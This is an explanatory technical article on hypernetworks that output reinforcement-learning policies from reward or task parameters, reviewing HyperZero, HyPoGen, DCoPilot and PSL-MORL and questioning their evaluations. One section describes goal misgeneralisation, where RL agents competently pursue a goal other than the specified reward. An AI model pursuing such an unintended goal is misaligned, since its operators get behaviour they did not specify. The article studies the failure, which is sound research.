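# Hypernetworks that generate reinforcement-learning policies from reward or task parameters

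## Families of tasks and networks that output policies

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, that second network is often a policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Given a description of a task, such as a running speed, the hypernetwork outputs a complete policy without further training. The description can also be a list of how much each of several rewards should count, or a picture of a goal.

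Hypernetworks that generate policies are appealing mostly because they save training time. In *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary learning algorithm for a million steps on each training task. Their hypernetwork, HyperZero, then produced policies for further tasks without any training on them. The drawback is that a generated policy's weights are an estimate, made from other tasks, of what training would have found. If someone requests a speed that no training run covered and the robot runs smoothly at a different speed, it is unclear whether the hypernetwork has produced a poor policy for the requested reward or a good policy for another one.

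### States, actions and rewards

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In each state the agent, the program that acts and learns, picks an action, and the world changes. The agent then receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the new state is. According to *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's tutorial on reinforcement learning, the agent aims to maximize its total reward, called the return.

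A common test subject is a simulated robot called the cheetah, a flat figure with two legs. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023), the agent that controls it receives 17 numbers for the position, angle and velocity of the body parts. An action sets how hard each joint pushes.

Most work shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number no larger than 1, so that the return from some moment on is

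r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy, written π, takes a state and gives an action (or the probabilities of several actions). The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Anyone who knows Q can rank the robot's possible actions without trying them.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the transition dynamics T (how the next state depends on the present state and action), a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The optimal policy of an MDP has the highest expected return, so the reward function defines good performance.

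### From one task to a family

A change to the reward function makes a different MDP, even if the robot and the ground under it stay the same. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues define a parameterised family of MDPs whose members share their states, actions and discount factor and differ in two places:

M(ψ, μ) = (S, A, T_μ, R_ψ, γ)

The reward parameters ψ specify the reward function, and the dynamics parameters μ specify the physics. For HyperZero's cheetah, ψ is the desired speed and μ is the torso length, which also changes the robot's weight and inertia. "Task parameter" refers to ψ, μ, or both.

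The speed task has a very simple reward. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced a method for adapting a network to a new task in a few training steps, uses

R_ψ = −|v − ψ|

where v is the robot's current speed. The reward is zero when the robot runs at exactly the target speed, and it drops by one for every unit of speed the robot is off, in either direction. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* has the same term plus a small charge for effort. A cheetah at speed 2 is doing perfectly if ψ = 2 and badly if ψ = 8, though its state is identical in the two cases.

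The idea of such a family is older than its use with hypernetworks. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) described environments whose dynamics and rewards depend on a fixed parameter that the agent cannot see. Its example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device, so the agent has to infer the type of visitor. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) widened the definition to include parameters that the agent can see, and required only that the parameter stay constant within an episode (one complete run of the task).

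Whether the agent needs to be told the parameter depends on what the parameter describes. A robot can infer the length of its own torso from how it moves, and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) takes this approach by giving its hypernetwork an inferred context. But the cheetah can't infer from its body or the ground that the operator wants a speed of 8 rather than 2, so someone has to supply ψ unless the agent can observe its rewards as it goes. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about varying rewards in general. They also found that this kind of variation is less studied than most. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 20 varied the reward, and none varied the reward alone.

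The specified reward is the reward function that a given ψ represents. If an operator enters ψ = 8, the specified reward is −|v − 8|, regardless of what the robot then does.

### Two ways to use the parameter

The simpler design is a conditioned policy,

a = π(s, ψ)

This is one network with one set of weights, the same for every task, and ψ enters it as an extra input beside the state. The alternative puts ψ into a hypernetwork H:

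θ = H(ψ)

a = π_θ(s)

Here the hypernetwork H runs once and outputs θ, the full set of weights for a policy. That policy then controls the robot using only the state, without receiving the task parameters ψ. For a new speed, H outputs a new θ, which defines a different policy network.

Only the hypernetwork's own weights, usually written Θ, learn anything. In training, H computes θ, the policy π_θ acts or predicts an action, and a loss function measures the error. The training algorithm traces that error back through the policy to θ, and then through H to Θ:

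dL/dΘ = dL/dθ · dθ/dΘ

The training algorithm adjusts the hypernetwork's parameters Θ, which slightly changes the next policy weights θ that the hypernetwork generates. It never stores a correction in θ itself. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) contrasts this with an ordinary network, which learns its weights directly from data. A hypernetwork's single set of parameters encodes a family of related models, as *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) notes. Because these models share parameters, a training step that improves the policy for speed 8 will generally also change the policies for speeds 7 and 9, and for speeds that nobody has tried.

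HyperZero generates policies with one hidden layer of 256 units. For a robot described by 17 numbers, the connections into that layer alone have 4,352 weights. In the speed task, HyperZero computes all of these weights from a single number, ψ.

The word "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016), which did not generate policies. Its hypernetwork took a short list of numbers describing one layer of a larger "main network" and produced the weights for that layer, so one small network could supply the weights for many layers. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters turned a list of four numbers into 12,544 weights, and the resulting classifier got 99.24% of the images right, against 99.28% for one trained in the usual way. The paper credits Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weights" of 1992, in which one network makes context-dependent changes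 to the weights of a second, and HyperNEAT, a 2009 method that evolves a small network to set the weights of a large one. Ha, Dai and Le trained both networks together by gradient descent rather than evolution. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists a wider range of inputs that hypernetworks now take, including task descriptions, network architectures, class labels and random noise.

### Where an unseen parameter can lie

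Zero-shot transfer means acting on a new task without any training or fine-tuning on it. The difficulty depends heavily on where the new task's parameter lies relative to the training parameters. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three cases.

Interpolation is use at a value inside the trained range. A generator trained on speeds 2 and 3 gets a request for 2.5.

Combinatorial interpolation means testing a policy on a new combination of parameter values that each appeared in training. In Kirk and colleagues' example, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that appeared only separately in training. For the cheetah, this would mean training at every speed with a standard torso and at every torso length with one standard speed, then testing a long torso at high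 speed. The same situation arises within ψ if the reward has several adjustable parts.

Extrapolation is use beyond the trained range: friction of 0.2 in the example above, or a speed of 12 when training stopped at 10.

Published tests measure interpolation more than extrapolation. HyperZero's speed experiments on the cheetah used 40 target speeds from −10 (backwards) to +10 in steps of 0.5, omitting zero because standing still is trivial. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues randomly chose 15% of these tasks, or six speeds, for testing. Most speeds chosen this way have a trained speed 0.5 away on at least one side, and the test includes extrapolation only when an end of the range is drawn. For their joint experiments, they also removed cells at random from a grid of speeds and torso lengths, so a missing combination usually has trained combinations all around it. This is a much easier test than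 the friction and gravity case, where training never varies the two factors together.

### Two ways to fail

When a policy does badly on a new task, the cause may be capability failure, in which the policy acts incompetently and serves no recognisable objective. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy competently pursues something other than the specified reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, a video-game agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to run there, and kept doing so after the coin moved. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when the policy gets low reward in the new conditions but its behaviour looks more like the work of something optimising a reward than like the output of an arbitrary policy.

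One agent can show both failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a secret order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralisation. It steered skilfully round every obstacle but still followed the bot, despite observing the repeated penalties. The reward had been correct throughout training, but following the expert had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

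Shah and colleagues add a condition that matters for robots with limits. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting. Provisionally, they take "capable" to mean that the system could do the task after a little tuning. They say a policy "has" a goal if it behaves in a way that does some task well, and they make no claim about what happens inside the network.

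Both failures differ from giving the system the wrong reward to begin with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this problem, goal misspecification, from goal misgeneralisation, and points out that a system can suffer from both. An operator who types 8 but meant 6 has misspecified the goal, which needs a different remedy from a network that receives the intended 8 and outputs a policy for 6. The two generalisation failures also need different remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model would probably reduce its capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse because the agent would plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

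### Whose reward does the policy serve?

The question of which goal a network's output is optimized for is unusually concrete when the output is a policy, because each value of ψ stands for a reward function, which makes the alternative goals easy to name. Given a ψ that was not in its training set, H might output a policy that optimizes the reward for that ψ, the reward for a nearby ψ from training, an objective that matches no ψ, or no objective at all.

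The obvious check, running the policy and adding up the specified reward, does not show why a policy falls short. For example, with ψ = 8 and the reward −|v − ψ|, three imaginary robots could all average −3 per step for different reasons. The first runs at a steady 5 although its body could manage 8, so its policy looks like a competent one for ψ = 5. The second reaches 8 but keeps falling over and spends three-eighths of its time motionless on the ground, so it is failing at the task it was given. The third also runs at 5, but its legs can go no faster, so it is doing as well at ψ = 8 as its body allows.

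Comparing returns across tasks does not solve the method's problem, because returns can fall as targets rise even when behaviour stays the same. A robot that lies still loses 1 per step when the target is 1 and 10 per step when the target is 10. Kirk and colleagues warn that when the reward functions of training and testing are not comparable, the size of the gap between the two scores may not be very informative.

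A competent policy can earn the very worst scores by pursuing the wrong goal. A cheetah that is told to run backwards at 4 but runs forwards at 4 without stumbling loses 8 per step, twice as much as one that never moves. Shah and colleagues saw the same thing with their spheres, where following the wrong bot earned a heavily negative score, while random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1.

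Good scores can also mislead when the new parameter is close to one used in training. If the target speed is 5.5 and the generated policy holds exactly 5, it loses only half a unit of reward per step, which can be mistaken for slightly imprecise control. Telling these cases apart requires checking what speed the robot held, how steadily it held it, and how the same run would have scored under other values of ψ.

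## Training a generator on tasks already solved

The most direct way to train a hypernetwork to output policies is to first train one agent per task with an ordinary learning algorithm, then use those agents as examples. Researchers record what each agent does, and the hypernetwork H learns to output weights that reproduce the recorded behaviour. This is usually called distillation, because it packs many trained networks into one. The hypernetwork learns through supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct answer, instead of trial and error.

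HyperZero is the clearest case of training a generator on solved tasks. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues treat a converged learning algorithm as a mapping from a task to a near-optimal policy and action-value function, which their hypernetwork approximates.

### Recording the experts

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw reward parameters ψ and dynamics parameters μ to define a task.
2. Train a new agent on that task alone for 1 million steps. The algorithm is TD3, which suits continuous actions such as joint forces and trains a policy network together with networks that estimate action values.
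3. Run the trained agent for 10 episodes and store every step.
4. Once every training task has its recordings, fit H to them.

A stored step consists of the task parameters, the state s, the agent's action a\*, the reward r, the next state s′, and q\*, the trained agent's estimate of the value of taking a\* in s. The asterisks mean "near-optimal".

Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated this procedure in *HyPoGen* with recordings of 1,000 steps, which makes 10,000 stored steps per task. At that rate, training on 34 of the 40 speeds in the cheetah's speed task gives H 340,000 examples of how to move. Generalising to a new speed depends on learning how movement should change with ψ, and H has only 34 examples of that.

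### Fitting actions and values

For each task, H outputs two sets of weights:

(θ, φ) = H(ψ, μ)

The weights θ define a policy π_θ, and the weights φ define an action-value function Q_φ. The prediction loss compares both with the recordings:

L_pred = E[(Q_φ(s, a\*) − q\*)²] + E[(π_θ(s) − a\*)²]

Here E is an average over stored steps. The first term is the error in the predicted value, and the second is the error in the predicted action.

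Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues add a temporal-difference loss:

L_TD = E[(r + γQ_φ(s′, a′) − q\*)²], where a′ = π_θ(s′)

This loss is based on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Ordinary temporal-difference learning uses r + γQ(s′, a′) as a target and moves the estimate for the current action towards it. HyperZero instead adjusts the estimate for the next state until the two sides of the equation agree. It keeps the value of the current action, q\*, fixed because that value comes from a fully trained agent.

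For example, if r = 1, γ = 0.99, q\* = 80 and the estimate for the next state is 78, then r + γQ is 78.22. An ordinary algorithm would lower its estimate for the current action from 80 towards 78.22. HyperZero keeps the 80 and raises the estimate for the next state towards 79.8, where r + γQ equals 80.

Of the terms in the two losses, only the squared difference between the generated policy's action and the expert's trains the policy directly. The value term in L_pred bypasses the policy because it uses the recorded action. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also stop the gradient of L_TD from flowing back through a′, so this loss changes the value weights φ but not the policy weights θ. The values can still influence the policy indirectly, since H computes θ and φ from a shared summary of the task, but neither loss pushes the policy towards actions with high Q_φ values.

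### What the method assumes

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues assume that the task parameters are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This is the standard condition for expecting a supervised learner to do well on new examples from the same distribution, but it gives no reason to expect good policies for parameters outside the trained range.

HyperZero also assumes that the learning algorithm has converged to a near-optimal solution on every training task. The paper's learning curves show that some TD3 agents were still improving after a million steps. HyperZero worked reasonably well anyway, and the paper concludes that this assumption can be relaxed "to an extent".

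If the convergence assumption fails, the hypernetwork could produce a policy for the wrong reward. Suppose the TD3 agent for ψ = 10 has learned to run smoothly at a speed of 8 and no faster. The recordings then pair ψ = 10 with 10,000 examples of running at 8. A hypernetwork that fits them perfectly will have zero training loss, but it will output a policy for speed 8 whenever someone requests 10.

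### The experiments

The experiments used the cheetah, a two-legged walker, and a finger that spins an object, all simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks. Desired speeds ran from −5 to +5 in steps of 0.25 for the walker and from −15 to +15 in steps of 1 for the finger, leaving out zero as the cheetah's range does. Other experiments varied the length of the torso or finger at one fixed speed, or varied speed and length together. For the cheetah, the experiments that varied both used a grid of 10 speeds by 9 torso lengths.

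Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues repeated the random 85/15 split of tasks with five seeds in each experiment and reported the average return.

They compared HyperZero with four alternatives:

- A conditioned policy, trained to predict the expert's actions.
- A conditioned policy paired with a conditioned value function, trained with the same losses as HyperZero.
- A conditioned policy trained with MAML, the method from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*.
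- PEARL, which has to infer the task from states and actions because it doesn't receive the task parameter.

MAML and PEARL tend to do poorly without adaptation, so Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also tested them after fine-tuning on expert recordings from the test task. HyperZero outperformed every alternative in all three environments without this fine-tuning, whether speed, body or both changed. The researchers describe its returns as "nearly full performance" compared with TD3 agents trained on the test tasks.

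Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues then tested two reduced versions of HyperZero, one without the temporal-difference loss and another without either that loss or the value function. Both did slightly worse than the full method. The researchers concede that the gains from the extra parts "may appear to be small", but suspect they would be larger for agents that work from camera images. The most reduced version trains on actions alone, without rewards or values in any form, yet does nearly as well as the full method.

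### How much the split tests

Random splits guard against a flattering choice of test tasks, but they make for a gentle test. With 40 speeds and six held out, the chance that at least one end of the range is among the six is

1 − (34/40)(33/39) ≈ 0.28

About 28% of splits involve extrapolation, and in most of those the new speed is just one step beyond the trained values. A set of five splits has roughly a 19% chance of including no extrapolation. About three-quarters of the held-out speeds inside the trained range have trained speeds immediately on both sides.

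The trained speeds are so close together that running at the nearest one loses little reward. *HyperZero*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues' guide to their released code, includes a command that trains cheetah agents with a linear reward function. If the reward rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at the target speed, a cheetah that holds a steady 5 earns 91% of the maximum when the requested speed is 5.5. None of the four alternatives runs the existing TD3 agent for the nearest trained speed, which would have been an informative baseline, so we can't tell from the returns how much HyperZero improves on reusing that agent.

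Ren and colleagues made the test harder by reversing the proportions, with 20% of the tasks for training and 80% for testing. They also introduced a generator of their own, HyPoGen, which learns from expert recordings as well. HyPoGen starts from a learned set of policy weights and applies eight predicted updates, arranged to resemble steps of gradient descent. The average returns on unseen speeds were:

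| Method | Cheetah | Finger | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioned policy | 433 | 380 | 152 |
| Conditioned policy with value function | 397 | 384 | 116 |
| HyperZero | 696 | 597 | 328 |
| HyPoGen | 819 | 835 | 436 |
| Expert agents | 870 | 976 | 723 |

HyperZero again outperforms the conditioned policies in this independent comparison, but it no longer performs close to the experts. It reaches 80% of the experts' return on the cheetah, 61% on the finger and 45% on the walker.

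Ren and colleagues also trained on cheetah speeds 1 and 10 only and tested on the whole numbers in between. HyperZero matched HyPoGen at the two trained speeds but lost much of its return at unseen speeds further from them. Staying inside the trained range is therefore little protection if the gaps between trained speeds are wide. Because the comparison is in returns, it does not show whether a cheetah asked to run at speed 5 ran well at some other speed or ran badly.

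### Was the comparison fair?

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues say that all methods shared the same network architecture, and that the conditioned policy with a value function differed from HyperZero only in how it used the task parameter. The layer sizes did match, since every method used the same network to turn the task parameter into a list of 256 numbers, and every policy had a single hidden layer of the same size. But the methods differed in their number of trainable weights.

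The published layer sizes are enough to count them. A generated cheetah policy takes 17 inputs, has 256 hidden units and gives 6 outputs, for a total of 6,150 weights, including the constant offset added at each unit. HyperZero computes each of these from the 256-number summary through a linear layer, which needs

6,150 × 256 + 6,150 ≈ 1.58 million weights

The conditioned policy joins the same summary to the 17 state inputs, so its policy layers need

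(256 + 17) × 256 + 256 + 256 × 6 + 6 ≈ 72,000 weights

HyperZero therefore has about 22 times as many adjustable weights in this part of the model. The shared network that processes the task parameter adds about 387,000 weights to each model, which lowers the policy's overall ratio to a little over four to one.

There are two possible explanations for HyperZero's advantage. Generating weights may be better suited to how behaviour varies across tasks, or the larger model may simply fit the experts better. Widening the conditioned policy's hidden layer to about 5,600 units would equalise the parameter counts and help distinguish between these explanations.

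Tests on simulated robot arms suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues also tested the methods on ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with unseen cube sizes, arm lengths and controller settings. HyperZero had a lower success rate than the plain conditioned policy in seven of eight comparisons, and both scored zero in the eighth. When the arm had to pick up and place cubes of unseen sizes, HyperZero succeeded in 26% of trials and the conditioned policy in 70%. The policies in these tests had an extra layer, so HyperZero had even more weights to predict.

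After further experiments, Ren and colleagues attributed the older methods' weak results on ManiSkill to the kinds of solution their designs favour, and ruled out a lack of capacity. But all of these tests varied physical properties, so they don't settle how much of HyperZero's lead when the desired speed varied came from its additional weights.

### One reward form for a data centre

*DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies distillation to data-centre cooling. The number of servers is a dynamics parameter μ, because adding servers changes how a room heats up. The temperature setting is a reward parameter ψ, because operators agree new temperature limits with tenants, which changes what counts as good cooling. Training a new agent after each change is too slow for rooms that need control decisions within minutes.

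In DCoPilot, a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, writes the reward function. It receives a description of the facility and the operator's objective in ordinary language, and it writes candidate reward functions as computer code in which the temperature target remains a variable. Li and colleagues train agents with each candidate at the extremes of the parameter ranges, report the results back to the model, and ask for improved versions. One reward function written in this way amounts to

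R = 1 − |T − ψ|/5 − 0.5P/100,000

where T is the room temperature, P is the total power consumption, and the code limits the result to between −1 and 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains an expert for each combination of server count and temperature setting, and H learns from recordings of the experts by minimising

L(Θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s), where θ = H(ψ, μ)

This loss falls as the generated policy gives more probability to the actions the experts took. Unlike HyperZero, DCoPilot has no value function and no temporal-difference loss. With eight combinations of parameters, the whole process took about 37 minutes, of which training the hypernetwork took 91 seconds.

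On unseen settings between the trained ones, DCoPilot's generated policies had an average temperature error of 0.31, compared with 1.22 for a conditioned policy. The conditioned policy's training loss fell faster, but its validation loss stayed higher, a sign of overfitting. Li and colleagues don't report layer sizes for either network, so here too a difference in capacity may have contributed to the gap.

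Temperature error is also only part of the specified reward. Under the formula above, being one degree away from the target lowers the reward as much as using 40,000 extra units of power. A policy that lets the room drift slightly to save a lot of electricity may still earn a very high reward. Checking this would require computing the full reward for the same runs.

Li and colleagues also had the language model write a separate reward function for each combination of parameters. The hypernetwork then failed to converge, with a loss about 100 times higher throughout training. They argue that a shared form keeps all the experts within one family of tasks. With separate forms, one expert's reward might penalise power heavily and another's hardly at all, and neither ψ nor μ would reflect the difference. The experts' behaviour would then vary in ways the hypernetwork could not predict from those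 two parameters, which are its only inputs.

Li and colleagues state several times that DCoPilot works by interpolating within the range of its training tasks, but one of their tests may go beyond it. The test takes a room through 100, 115, 135 and 185 servers, while their main test of generalisation covers 100 to 150. They don't list the server counts used in training. If these stopped at 150, the generated policy extrapolated substantially and still reportedly kept the temperature within its limits throughout. This would be extrapolation to new dynamics. The test gives no evidence about unseen rewards, because the temperature target was always 22 °C.

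Some of the comparisons with rival methods also need caution. LLM4PID has a language model write the code for a conventional feedback controller. Li and colleagues report identical average errors for LLM4PID and DCoPilot, 0.43 °C across temperature limits and 0.38 °C across server counts. A copying error seems more likely than two very different controllers tying twice to the second decimal place, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Li and colleagues also claim that DCoPilot performs best in all five groups of tasks, but in their own table a version without feedback from the extreme cases had smaller temperature violations in one group, at 0.07 °C against 0.18 °C.

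All these results come from simulation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real airflow and sensor noise could disrupt the policies, and that a reward that discourages violations doesn't guarantee safe temperatures in the worst case.

### What imitation leaves out

A distilled hypernetwork learns from optimal or near-optimal behaviour, and only indirectly from the reward that made it optimal. DCoPilot uses the reward to train the experts, but the loss for H contains only states and actions. HyperZero keeps some reward information in r and q\*, but uses it to train the value function. Since r and q\* cover only the actions the experts chose, the recordings contain no bad actions with low values for comparison.

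Different rewards can also lead to the same recordings. Suppose one cheetah's reward is highest at exactly speed ψ, while another receives a fixed reward for any speed of at least ψ, minus a small penalty for effort. On level ground both run at ψ, the second because going faster would waste effort. If a strong wind pushes them from behind, the first should brake and the second should let the wind speed it up. A hypernetwork trained only on recordings from level ground has no basis for choosing between these responses.

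The recordings also cover only situations that experts get into. A generated policy that makes small errors can drift into states that no expert visited, such as a half-completed fall, and has no examples of how to recover. Ren and colleagues identify this mismatch as a main reason why imitation generalises poorly. The mismatch tends to cause capability failure, and can occur even if H has captured the effect of ψ correctly.

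An unseen ψ has no expert, so it provides no training signal. Between trained values, H's output depends on its architecture and on the pattern it fits to the experts. If every expert runs at its requested speed, a smooth hypernetwork will probably continue that pattern for nearby requests, but one that switched abruptly from one trained speed to the next would have an equally low loss. Scoring the generated policies with the reward formula could distinguish the two, since the formula applies to any run and any ψ, but distillation never does this during training.

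## Training a generator by reinforcement learning over reward weights

A hypernetwork can learn from the rewards its policies earn instead of copying experts. H outputs a policy, the policy runs in a simulator, and the resulting reward determines how H changes. PSL-MORL, Hyper-MORL and MORLAX all train this way on tasks with several rewards. The task parameter is a list of weights that sets how much each reward counts.

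### Trading one reward against another

A robot that runs fast uses more energy than one that stands still, so no single policy is best at both speed and economy. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate. In one version of the cheetah task, as Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Momba*, describe it, each step brings two rewards:

r₁ = min(v, 4) + 1

r₂ = 5 − Σaᵢ²

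Here v is the forward speed and aᵢ is the action at joint i, so r₁ rewards speed up to 4 and r₂ rewards saving energy. Summing each reward over an episode gives a vector of returns, J = (J₁, J₂).

The reward weights ω = (ω₁, ω₂) are never negative and sum to one. They turn the vector into a single number,

ω·J = ω₁J₁ + ω₂J₂

and the specified reward at each step is ω·r. Suppose a cheetah can run at speed 4 and earn (5, 3) per step, jog at speed 2 and earn (3, 4.5), or lie still and earn (1, 5). With ω = (0.5, 0.5), running is best. With ω = (0.3, 0.7) the cheetah should jog, and with ω = (0.1, 0.9) it should lie still.

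One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. These policies form the Pareto set, and their returns form the Pareto front. If every reward weight is above zero, a policy that maximises ω·J is Pareto optimal. However, a Pareto-optimal policy on an inward-bending part of the front does not maximise ω·J for any ω.

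Researchers usually judge a method by two scores for the whole set of policies it finds. Hypervolume is the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the front, which is an area when there are two objectives. For the running and motionless cheetahs, measured from (0, 0), it is 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17, and adding the jogger raises it to 20. Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring points on the front, and lower is better. Adding the jogger reduces it from 20 to 5.25.

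Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022) point out in *PD-MORL* that hypervolume can rise when only one objective improves. Štafa and colleagues note that clustering the solutions together can produce a perfect sparsity score. Neither score depends on which ω produced which policy, so neither can show that a policy matches its reward weights.

### Rewarding the hypernetwork directly

The training objective is

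max over Θ of E[ω·J(π_θ)], where θ = H(ω)

The average is over reward weights ω drawn from a chosen distribution. For each ω, the training algorithm runs the generated policy, estimates the gradient of ω·J with respect to θ, and backpropagates it through H.

Training H by reinforcement learning removes the need for an expert on every task. The generated policy loses reward when it stumbles, so H can learn to output a policy that recovers. A policy that moves smoothly but strikes the wrong balance between speed and energy use also loses reward, whereas a hypernetwork distilled from an expert with the wrong balance would copy it.

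Training on the specified reward doesn't guarantee a policy that optimizes it. Štafa and colleagues tested two conditioned policies, CAPQL and GPI-LS, on the same family of robot tasks. On a hard task, both had trouble finding a way to move forward and ended up with policies that saved energy whatever the reward weights. Momba, a version of CAPQL with a better network and a different loss for its value estimates, found policies that moved forward. Since the objective was nearly the same, this suggests that the learning process caused the collapse to energy-saving policies.

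The objective is also an average, so if 1% of the drawn reward weights fall in some region, H can perform badly there with little effect on its overall score. Regions with large returns affect the average more than regions with small ones, and Štafa and colleagues note that the size of returns can change considerably with ω.

### PSL-MORL: a shared policy with generated adjustments

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built PSL-MORL on top of PD-MORL, a conditioned policy. Training repeats four steps:

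1. Ten parallel processes each draw an ω uniformly from all possible reward weights.
2. H computes H(ω), and the algorithm mixes it with θ₁, an ordinary set of policy weights: θ = (1 − α)θ₁ + αH(ω).
3. The policy π_θ acts, and the algorithm stores each step with its full vector of rewards.
4. A standard learning algorithm takes a batch of stored steps and updates both H and θ₁.

The standard algorithm is TD3 for robots and DDQN for tasks with discrete actions. Because the stored rewards are vectors, either algorithm can recompute the reward for an old step under a different ω.

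PSL-MORL also inherits a feature of PD-MORL that departs from the specified reward. Basaklar and colleagues explain it with an example in which ω = (0.9, 0.1) and the agent must choose between two actions. The first has estimated returns of (0.9, 1) and the second (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the specified reward favours the second action. Basaklar and colleagues regard this as a mistake that arises because the objectives have different scales. They multiply each sum by the cosine of the angle between ω and the estimated returns, which gives about 0.68 and 0.13, and the first action wins. That may well be what a user with those preferences had in mind, but the policy is no longer maximising ω·J. (In practice both methods measure the angle from an adjusted ω, fitted to solutions that training has already found.)

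Liu and colleagues tested PSL-MORL on five simulated robots with two objectives each. The objectives are forward speed and energy saving for three of the robots, forward speed and jumping height for the one-legged hopper, and speed in two different directions for the four-legged ant. The table gives hypervolumes in millions, averaged over six runs. The last column is for a version without θ₁, where H generates the whole policy.

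| Robot | PD-MORL | PSL-MORL | H(ω) alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 5.41 | 5.36 | 1.47 |
| Cheetah | 5.89 | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| Ant | 7.48 | 8.63 | 1.39 |
| Swimmer | 0.0321 | 0.0322 | 0.0211 |
| Hopper | 18.8 | 19.5 | 8.3 |

PSL-MORL has a higher hypervolume than PD-MORL on four robots, but the gain is large only for the ant. Štafa and colleagues put the highest possible hypervolume for the cheetah at 6.25 million, so both methods are near the maximum there. PSL-MORL also has lower sparsity on every robot except the hopper, where its sparsity is more than twice PD-MORL's.

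Even the gain on the ant is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) ran PD-MORL nine times on the ant and found a standard deviation of 1.13 million, about the size of PSL-MORL's lead. On the hopper, their runs of PD-MORL averaged 5.84 million, less than a third of the figure in the table.

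The other benchmark is a binary tree with a fruit at the end of every branch. Each fruit has six nutritional values, and the agent should pick the one that best suits ω. In a tree seven levels deep, PSL-MORL reached a higher hypervolume than PD-MORL (11,786 against 11,420). However, Liu and colleagues list PSL-MORL's sparsity as "N/A", which by their definition means that the front contained just one solution and so offered no choice of trade-offs.

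### How much of the policy does H generate?

The shared weights θ₁ are the same for every ω. The policies for two sets of reward weights, ω and ω′, therefore differ by

α[H(ω) − H(ω′)]

The published robot results use α = 0.01, or 0.03 for the hopper. The list of settings gives 0.05 for the cheetah and the ant, but their published scores match those from the runs at 0.01. If H outputs numbers about as large as those in θ₁, 97% to 99% of each generated policy is common to all preferences. Much larger outputs could offset the small α, but Liu and colleagues don't report their size.

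The policies may not need H to behave differently for different reward weights, because in the detailed pseudocode the generated policy also receives ω as an input alongside the state. With α = 0, PSL-MORL would be a plain policy conditioned on ω, much like PD-MORL. Liu and colleagues tried twelve values of α from 0.01 to 0.50 but not zero, which would have isolated the hypernetwork's contribution.

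Within that range, larger values of α generally gave worse results. The ant's hypervolume fell from 8.63 million at α = 0.01 to 3.17 million at α = 0.50, and the walker's fell from 5.36 million to 2.84 million. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of H alone to unstable training and present the mixing rule as the solution. That is plausible, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the conditioned policy accounts for most of the performance and the generated part helps only when it is small. They also chose α for each robot using the same scores they reported, which slightly favours their method.

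Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem that PSL-MORL has a higher Rademacher complexity than PD-MORL. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1, and a class that fits them well can represent many different patterns. Liu and colleagues take the higher complexity to mean that PSL-MORL can tailor its policy more closely to each preference.

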